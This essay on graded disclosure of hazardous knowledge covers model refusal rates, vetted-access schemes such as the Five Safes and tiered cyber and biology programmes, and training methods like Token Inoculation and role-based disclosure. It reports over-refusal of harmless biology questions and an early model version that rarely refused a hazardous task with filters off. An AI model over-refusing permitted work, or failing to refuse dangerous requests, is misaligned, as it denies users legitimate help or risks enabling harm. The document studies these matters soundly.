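Anthropic was moving in a similar direction before GPT-5. Yuan and colleagues point out that Anthropic's February 2025 report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet described a preference for more helpful responses that also followed the company's policy. Anthropic's current rules also allow the model to give a partial answer if it says the answer is partial.

In biology, though, Anthropic's models looked much more binary in the spring of 2026. After allowing for the type of task and the level of risk, Weidener and colleagues found that the odds of a refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others. This estimate is rough, and a more cautious method gives a range of about 6 to 78. Nearly all of these refusals gave the same kind of reason, which suggests that the models used standard templates rather than judging each task afresh. On a separate set of 15 clearly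 harmful prompts, every Anthropic refusal came from a content filter. When a filter blocks the whole response, the user gets no partial answer, even if the model could have written a good one.

A company's policy is a poor guide to how each of its models behaves, because models from the same company differed widely. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96% of the clearly harmful prompts, while the cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite refused 45%. On the dual-use prompts in OpenSafeIntent, however, Flash Lite had one of the highest scores for safe and useful answers, at 0.59, compared with 0.53 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its safe answers were also about equally useful however the researchers worded the question, while Claude's varied a good deal in usefulness. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5.5 refused all of the clearly harmful prompts, and GPT-5.4 Mini refused 11%.

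A flagship model's refusals can change between versions. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version, with the biological filters switched off, that rarely refused one hazardous task, although a similar early version of GPT-6 Astra had refused it. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every time. The filters had made up for the early version's failure to refuse, since versions with the full set of safeguards refused throughout.

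## Restricting who gets the detail

When a statistical agency rounds a figure, hides it or adds noise to it, every reader gets the same version. The agency can also publish a rough version for everyone and let approved people work with the exact figure.

Statistical agencies usually offer three levels of access: public files for anyone, more detailed files for researchers who sign a licence, and secure research data centres, where researchers can analyse the most detailed records on the agency's computers but can't copy them. At a centre, an economist could include the two exact benefit payments from county D in an analysis of 10,000 people and leave with the overall pattern. The staff who check the results would not let the economist take out a table showing county D alone.

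### The Five Safes

The UK Office for National Statistics drew up the best-known framework for these decisions in 2003, while planning a centre of this kind. It is now called the Five Safes, and Green and Ritchie (2023), in *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework*, describe it as the default in many countries. It consists of five questions:

- Safe projects: is this an appropriate use of the data?
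- Safe people: how far can the agency trust the users?
- Safe settings: how well does the place where they work protect the data?
- Safe outputs: could the results expose anyone?
- Safe data: is the level of detail appropriate?

Green and Ritchie show how the answers might differ for three versions of the same dataset.

| | Projects | People | Settings | Outputs | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
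| Public file | No control | No control | No control | No control | Full anonymisation |
| Licensed download | Online application | Licence | Online guidance | No control | Little geographical detail |
| Secure centre | Application reviewed by a person | Compulsory training | Isolated computers | Staff check everything | Only names and similar details removed |

Each of the five counts is a scale, and strong controls on one can make up for weak controls on another, though the name has misled some people into thinking that a system must be safe on all five. Critics have also called the framework a box-ticking exercise. Green and Ritchie agree that people can use it that way, and mention a British government body that declares itself "Five Safes compliant", a label they consider meaningless.

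Ritchie has suggested deciding the level of detail last. Once an agency knows who wants the data, why, and where they will work, it can remove only as much detail as those arrangements require. An agency publishing to the world has to set the level of detail first, with the most dangerous reader in mind.

A licence justifies only some trust. The Five Safes website explains that licensed researchers can be careless or forgetful, so agencies still remove a lot of detail from the files these researchers download, though less than from public files.

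### What vetting does to the risk-utility map

Suppose the magician explains the cabinet trick in full to anyone who proves that they are a psychology student, and tells everyone else nothing. Eight in ten students can prove it, and one rival in ten passes with a borrowed letter. The full explanation had a utility of 10 and a risk of 10, so this policy has an average utility of 8 and an average risk of 1. That is better on both scales than giving everybody the hint about an unchecked assumption, which had a utility of 6 and a risk of 2.

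More generally, if vetting admits a share *h* of honest users and a share *m* of misusers, a full answer with utility *U* and risk *R* provides utility *hU* at risk *mR*. Admitting people at random makes *h* and *m* equal, which gives the straight line between refusing and answering in full. The better the vetting separates honest users from misusers, the further the policy falls below that line.

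Vetting works even when honest users and misusers need the same fact. When an honest user and a misuser both wanted the exact number from 1 to 8, telling them which half it was in was no better than answering at random. Vetting would give honest users 80% of the benefit of a full answer and misusers 10%. Dwork and Naor pointed out that a public database has no key to distinguish honest readers from snoopers, and a credential is a rough substitute for one.

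The calculation assumes that people keep the answer to themselves. If the rival with the borrowed letter tells all the others, the risk returns to 10. A research centre guards against this by keeping the records on its own computers, but nobody can stop a person from leaving with a trick they have understood.

### Delay, favouritism and insiders

Vetting takes up staff time and makes applicants wait. A researcher with a two-year project has time for an application form and a training course, but a nurse treating a patient needs the information immediately.

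It also favours people who already belong to well-known institutions. A retired engineer who maintains widely used free software may lack a university's letterhead and staff to fill in the forms. In 2026, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in 15 countries to Project Glasswing, a restricted cybersecurity programme, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing*. A water company elsewhere may run the same flawed software. It will benefit if an approved organisation finds a flaw and the software's maker fixes it for everyone, but it can't use the programme's model to check its own systems.

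Insiders are the hardest problem when the secret can do great harm. Spies inside the atomic bomb project gave the Soviet Union far more than the Smyth Report did, and staff at a security company who already knew the details of the DNS flaw confirmed it. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory. He died before prosecutors could charge him, and a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone was not enough to settle the matter. If the FBI was right, the attacker was someone whom almost any vetting based on credentials would have admitted.

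The risk of a leak grows with the number of people approved. Suppose each person has a 1% chance of leaking the secret in a given year, through malice, carelessness or a stolen password. With 25 people, the chance of at least one leak that year is 22%. With 75 people, it is 53%.

Testing for expertise is also awkward, because expertise makes a misuser more dangerous. If the magician asked for proof of membership in a magicians' society, the rival would pass and the student would fail.

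Checking results is slow too. The UK Data Service screens what researchers take out of its Secure Lab, and a proper check must also consider earlier results, since a reader may be able to subtract one table from another. A research centre can manage this because few people use it. If a language model gave a million sensitive answers a day and a reviewer spent five minutes on each, the developer would need more than 10,000 full-time reviewers.

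### Matching answers to credentials

Earlier attempts to judge users' intentions from their wording failed because anyone can claim a legitimate purpose. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposed using evidence that is harder to fake, such as an employer's confirmation that someone works in a virology laboratory.

The system would classify each answer as the model writes it. Only users with the right credentials would receive answers in a restricted category, and the system would refuse clearly harmful requests no matter who made them. Wybitul suggests starting with two categories. Most answers would need no verification, but those on advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity would require a work email address and confirmation from the user's institution. When the classifier was unsure, the model would continue answering and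 the developer would keep a record for review.

Wybitul argues that this would also stop people from assembling a harmful answer out of harmless-looking pieces, because unverified users could not get the pieces. But that depends on restricting the pieces, and some of them are ordinary science. His example is a basic question about how antibodies recognise viruses, which many biology students need to ask. The developer would have to choose between withholding useful teaching from those students and leaving the pieces available to unverified users.

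Wybitul's proposal achieves less than its title suggests, because a credential shows who somebody is but is only weak evidence of what they want. Wybitul acknowledges problems with privacy, unequal access and wrongly blocked answers, and doesn't settle how to choose the categories or carry out the checks.

Irregular's *Navigating Dual-Use* (2024) gives a good reason to restrict expert knowledge rather than basic techniques. Basic techniques are useful to many people and easy to find elsewhere. Expert knowledge is harder to find, and most of the people who need it work for organisations that can vouch for them. As the subject gets more specialised, verification therefore inconveniences fewer honest users and keeps more from people who would misuse it.

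### One model under two names

Anthropic put a version of this into practice in June 2026, when it released one underlying model as two products. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone, and passed questions on some subjects to an older model. Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, was for a small group of people defending computer systems. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that under 5% of Fable sessions triggered the safeguards. Less than three months before the release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a model of this class and had let only a handful of organisations use one.

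The versions released on 9 November are divided in the same way. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes the two as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Users have to apply for access to Mythos, through one verification programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences.

Some limits remain after approval for Mythos. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which covers Mythos and some of the company's other models, has had three tiers since October.

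| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Authorised test attacks, writing programs that exploit flaws | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
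| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but now longer because of demand | None |

An individual who applies for the Defense tier shows a passport or similar document, may have to take a live selfie, and describes their work. This establishes the applicant's name, but the description is not much better evidence of intent than the wording of a question. The name still matters because Anthropic keeps records of most participants' use and can withdraw access, so a misuser takes a risk that an anonymous one doesn't.

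The higher tiers have more requirements. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been in business for a year, employ at least two certified testers, and show recent work for a client. The US government helps review every application for the Specialized tier. All tiers forbid extortion, election interference and mass destruction of data.

The programme has a counterpart for each of the Five Safes. Identity and background checks concern people, the description of the work concerns projects, and requirements for secure logins and company-controlled devices concern settings. Anthropic adjusts the level of detail the model gives in each tier to fit these other controls, much as Ritchie recommended.

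Outputs get the least attention, since no one reviews most answers before the user sees them. One exception is when a security firm uses the model on behalf of customers. The customers are not allowed to query the model or see its raw output, and receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. A research centre treats the people who read its visitors' work in nearly the same way.

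#### A weaker model for biology

Progress has been slower in biology. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it judged that the model could give real help to someone making a weapon. The blocked questions went to a less capable model, at first Claude Opus 4.8 and later Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update in August cut these diversions by about 85%, mostly by letting through everyday questions about health and education. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so the company conceded that Fable was not yet usable for professional research. Anthropic's life sciences programme now gives approved professionals more permissive safeguards.

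Diverting a question to a weaker model is a kind of graded disclosure. The user gets an answer, can see that the model has changed, and is more likely to learn something than from a refusal. But the weaker model may also reason less well about the harmless part of the question, and how much danger remains in its answer depends on what its training happened to cover.

OpenAI also gives vetted users more detail than the public. At both companies, how much detail a person can get depends on vetting, but the model still has to choose what to write.

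### Levels for biological data

Developers can also apply tiers before training by controlling the data models learn from. In early 2026, researchers writing in *Science* proposed five Biosecurity Data Levels, modelled on the safety levels for laboratories. Most biological data would stay open. The strictest controls would cover the small share from which a model could learn most about making a pathogen more dangerous, and approved scientists could work with those data in secure settings.

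Measurements of this kind are better suited to restriction than most hazardous knowledge. A model can't reliably predict experimental results from general principles, so someone without the data would have to repeat the laboratory work. The scheme also resembles a research centre more closely than a vetted chatbot does, because scientists could analyse the data without taking them away.

It would have to start early, though, because assigning a level to data already on thousands of computers protects very little. The countries that supply samples would also want a say in who gets access, as they did in the bird flu dispute. The managed access to the protein variants that Wittmann and colleagues withheld is much smaller in scale, with one organisation reviewing requests for one study.

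### Locking the knowledge inside the model

A developer that serves both the public and vetted experts needs one model that can provide hazardous knowledge to the experts and withhold it from everyone else. Lee, Han and Yun (2026) describe a method called Token Inoculation in *Mark, Don't Erase*. They put a special symbol before the hazardous sentences in a model's training text, then trained the model to answer hazardous questions when the symbol was present and refuse them when it was absent.

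Without the symbol, their main model's score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology fell from 79.2% to 17.9%. Guessing would score 25%, but the model refused most of the questions. Its average score on other subjects, including harmless biology, fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%. Ordinary refusal training lowered the hazardous score to 1.9%, but it also lowered the average on other subjects to 47.9%. Of 166 harmless virology questions, the model with ordinary training refused 97 and the one with the symbol refused 33.

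Across 24 training runs, the models that kept more of the hazardous knowledge were also better at refusing only hazardous questions, probably because a model that has learned the hazardous answers can tell more precisely which questions lead to them. This counts against removing such material altogether, as Moonshot did with cyberattacks, at least for a developer that keeps control of its model.

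Users can't unlock the answers by typing the symbol, because it works only at the start of the reply, where the company's software can place it. When the researchers put it in the question, the model refused slightly more often. A company could add the symbol to replies for verified users, but Lee and colleagues designed the method to make refusals more precise, not to run such a scheme, and a single symbol could separate users into only two groups. Anyone who obtained the model itself could also add the symbol, so the method doesn't protect open-weight models.

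### Different answers for the intern and the executive

In *Contextual Candour*, Srivastav, Pape and colleagues (2026) trained models to give more than two levels of detail. They invented four kinds of employee and company records with eight layers of information, from a project's public description to board decisions. An intern may see the first layer, an analyst three, a manager six and an executive all eight. The model receives the whole record, gets the employee's role from the system, and answers the question.

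In one record, the intern is allowed to know that the company is building a mobile app to please its customers. The analyst may also know that the app costs $6.7 million, and the manager may also know its annual running cost. Only the executive may know about the plan to poach a competitor's engineers.

During training, other models scored each answer. They rewarded detail that suited the role and penalised any forbidden fact, even if it was reworded or rounded. The table shows the results for the best of three models on the company records. An answer counts as a leak if it revealed at least one fact above the employee's level.

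| | Answers that leaked | Correct answers | Correct answers without a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 46.5% | 89.6% | 48.5% |
| A gate that allows or refuses each question | 61.0% | 95.2% | 37.1% |
| Training for graduated disclosure | 6.3% | 96.4% | 90.3% |

The gate did worst because it controlled only whether the model answered. When a question passed, an ordinary model answered it with access to the whole record.

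That is a real weakness, but the comparison exaggerates it. The researchers' rule for refusing applied only to questions that used words such as "salary" or "acquisition", from employees who could not see the top two layers. An intern who asked for a revenue breakdown was supposed to get an answer, though only a very general one was fully permitted. A stricter rule would have reduced leaks but refused more questions. A company could also keep the board's decisions out of the records that an intern's model reads, so the model could not leak them. Srivastav and colleagues reply that large organisations mix sensitive and ordinary facts in millions of documents and can't separate them all.

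The averages also include executives, who made up a quarter of the test and were allowed to see everything. If no answer given to an executive counted as a leak, the leak rate for everyone else was about 8.4% with the new training and 81% with the gate. At 8.4%, an employee who asked ten questions would have a 58% chance of learning at least one forbidden fact, assuming leaks were independent.

Results on clinical records varied more. The best model leaked in 9.7% of cases, but Llama leaked in 38.4%, down from 45.2% with instructions alone. Most of the best model's remaining leaks were approximate, and about one in twenty was exact. Even an approximate leak can do harm in a medical record, because "a serious heart condition" gives away most of what the patient wanted to keep private, whereas a rounded figure in a sales report may be harmless.

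The study assumes that the system already knows each person's role, so it doesn't test whether an intern could pose as an executive. The protected facts also come from documents that the company supplies, so the researchers could list the facts forbidden to each role and check every answer against the list, as an agency can with its own file. A developer has no such list for everything a model has learned about biology. An intern who can't get the board's plans from the model probably can't find them elsewhere, but someone who wants to misuse a model may be able to get a general fact from a textbook.

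Still, the experiment shows that developers can teach a model to give several levels of detail on one subject, and that instructions alone are a poor way to do it. A company with three tiers of vetted users needs a model with that skill at least as much as a company that serves only the public.

### What everyone else should get

Vetting leaves open what to tell people who have not been vetted. The magician refuses them, but giving them the hint about an unchecked assumption would raise the average utility from 8 to 9.2 and the average risk from 1 to 2.8. That is 1.2 more units of utility for 1.8 more units of risk, so the hint is worth giving only if *k*, the utility the magician would give up to avoid one unit of risk, is below 0.67. Without vetting, the hint was better than refusing for any *k* below 3.

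Most of the students now get the full explanation, while nine in ten rivals remain unverified, so rivals make up a larger share of the people asking for the same hint. Good vetting is therefore a reason to be more cautious with people who remain unverified.

This holds only if most honest users apply. Suppose only three in ten students apply, because the rest are in a hurry or don't want to send a stranger their papers. The hint would then add 4.2 units of utility for the same 1.8 units of risk, and would be worth giving for any *k* below about 2.3.

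A public chatbot is probably closer to this second case. Anthropic's cybersecurity programme isn't open to people on its free plan, and few people will submit a passport to ask one question about a disease. For these users, the options are still a full answer, a partial answer or a refusal.

The partial answer can be shorter because experts have another way to get the rest. The notice that the model attaches to every answer on a restricted subject can also include instructions on how to apply for the missing details, for honest users who need them.
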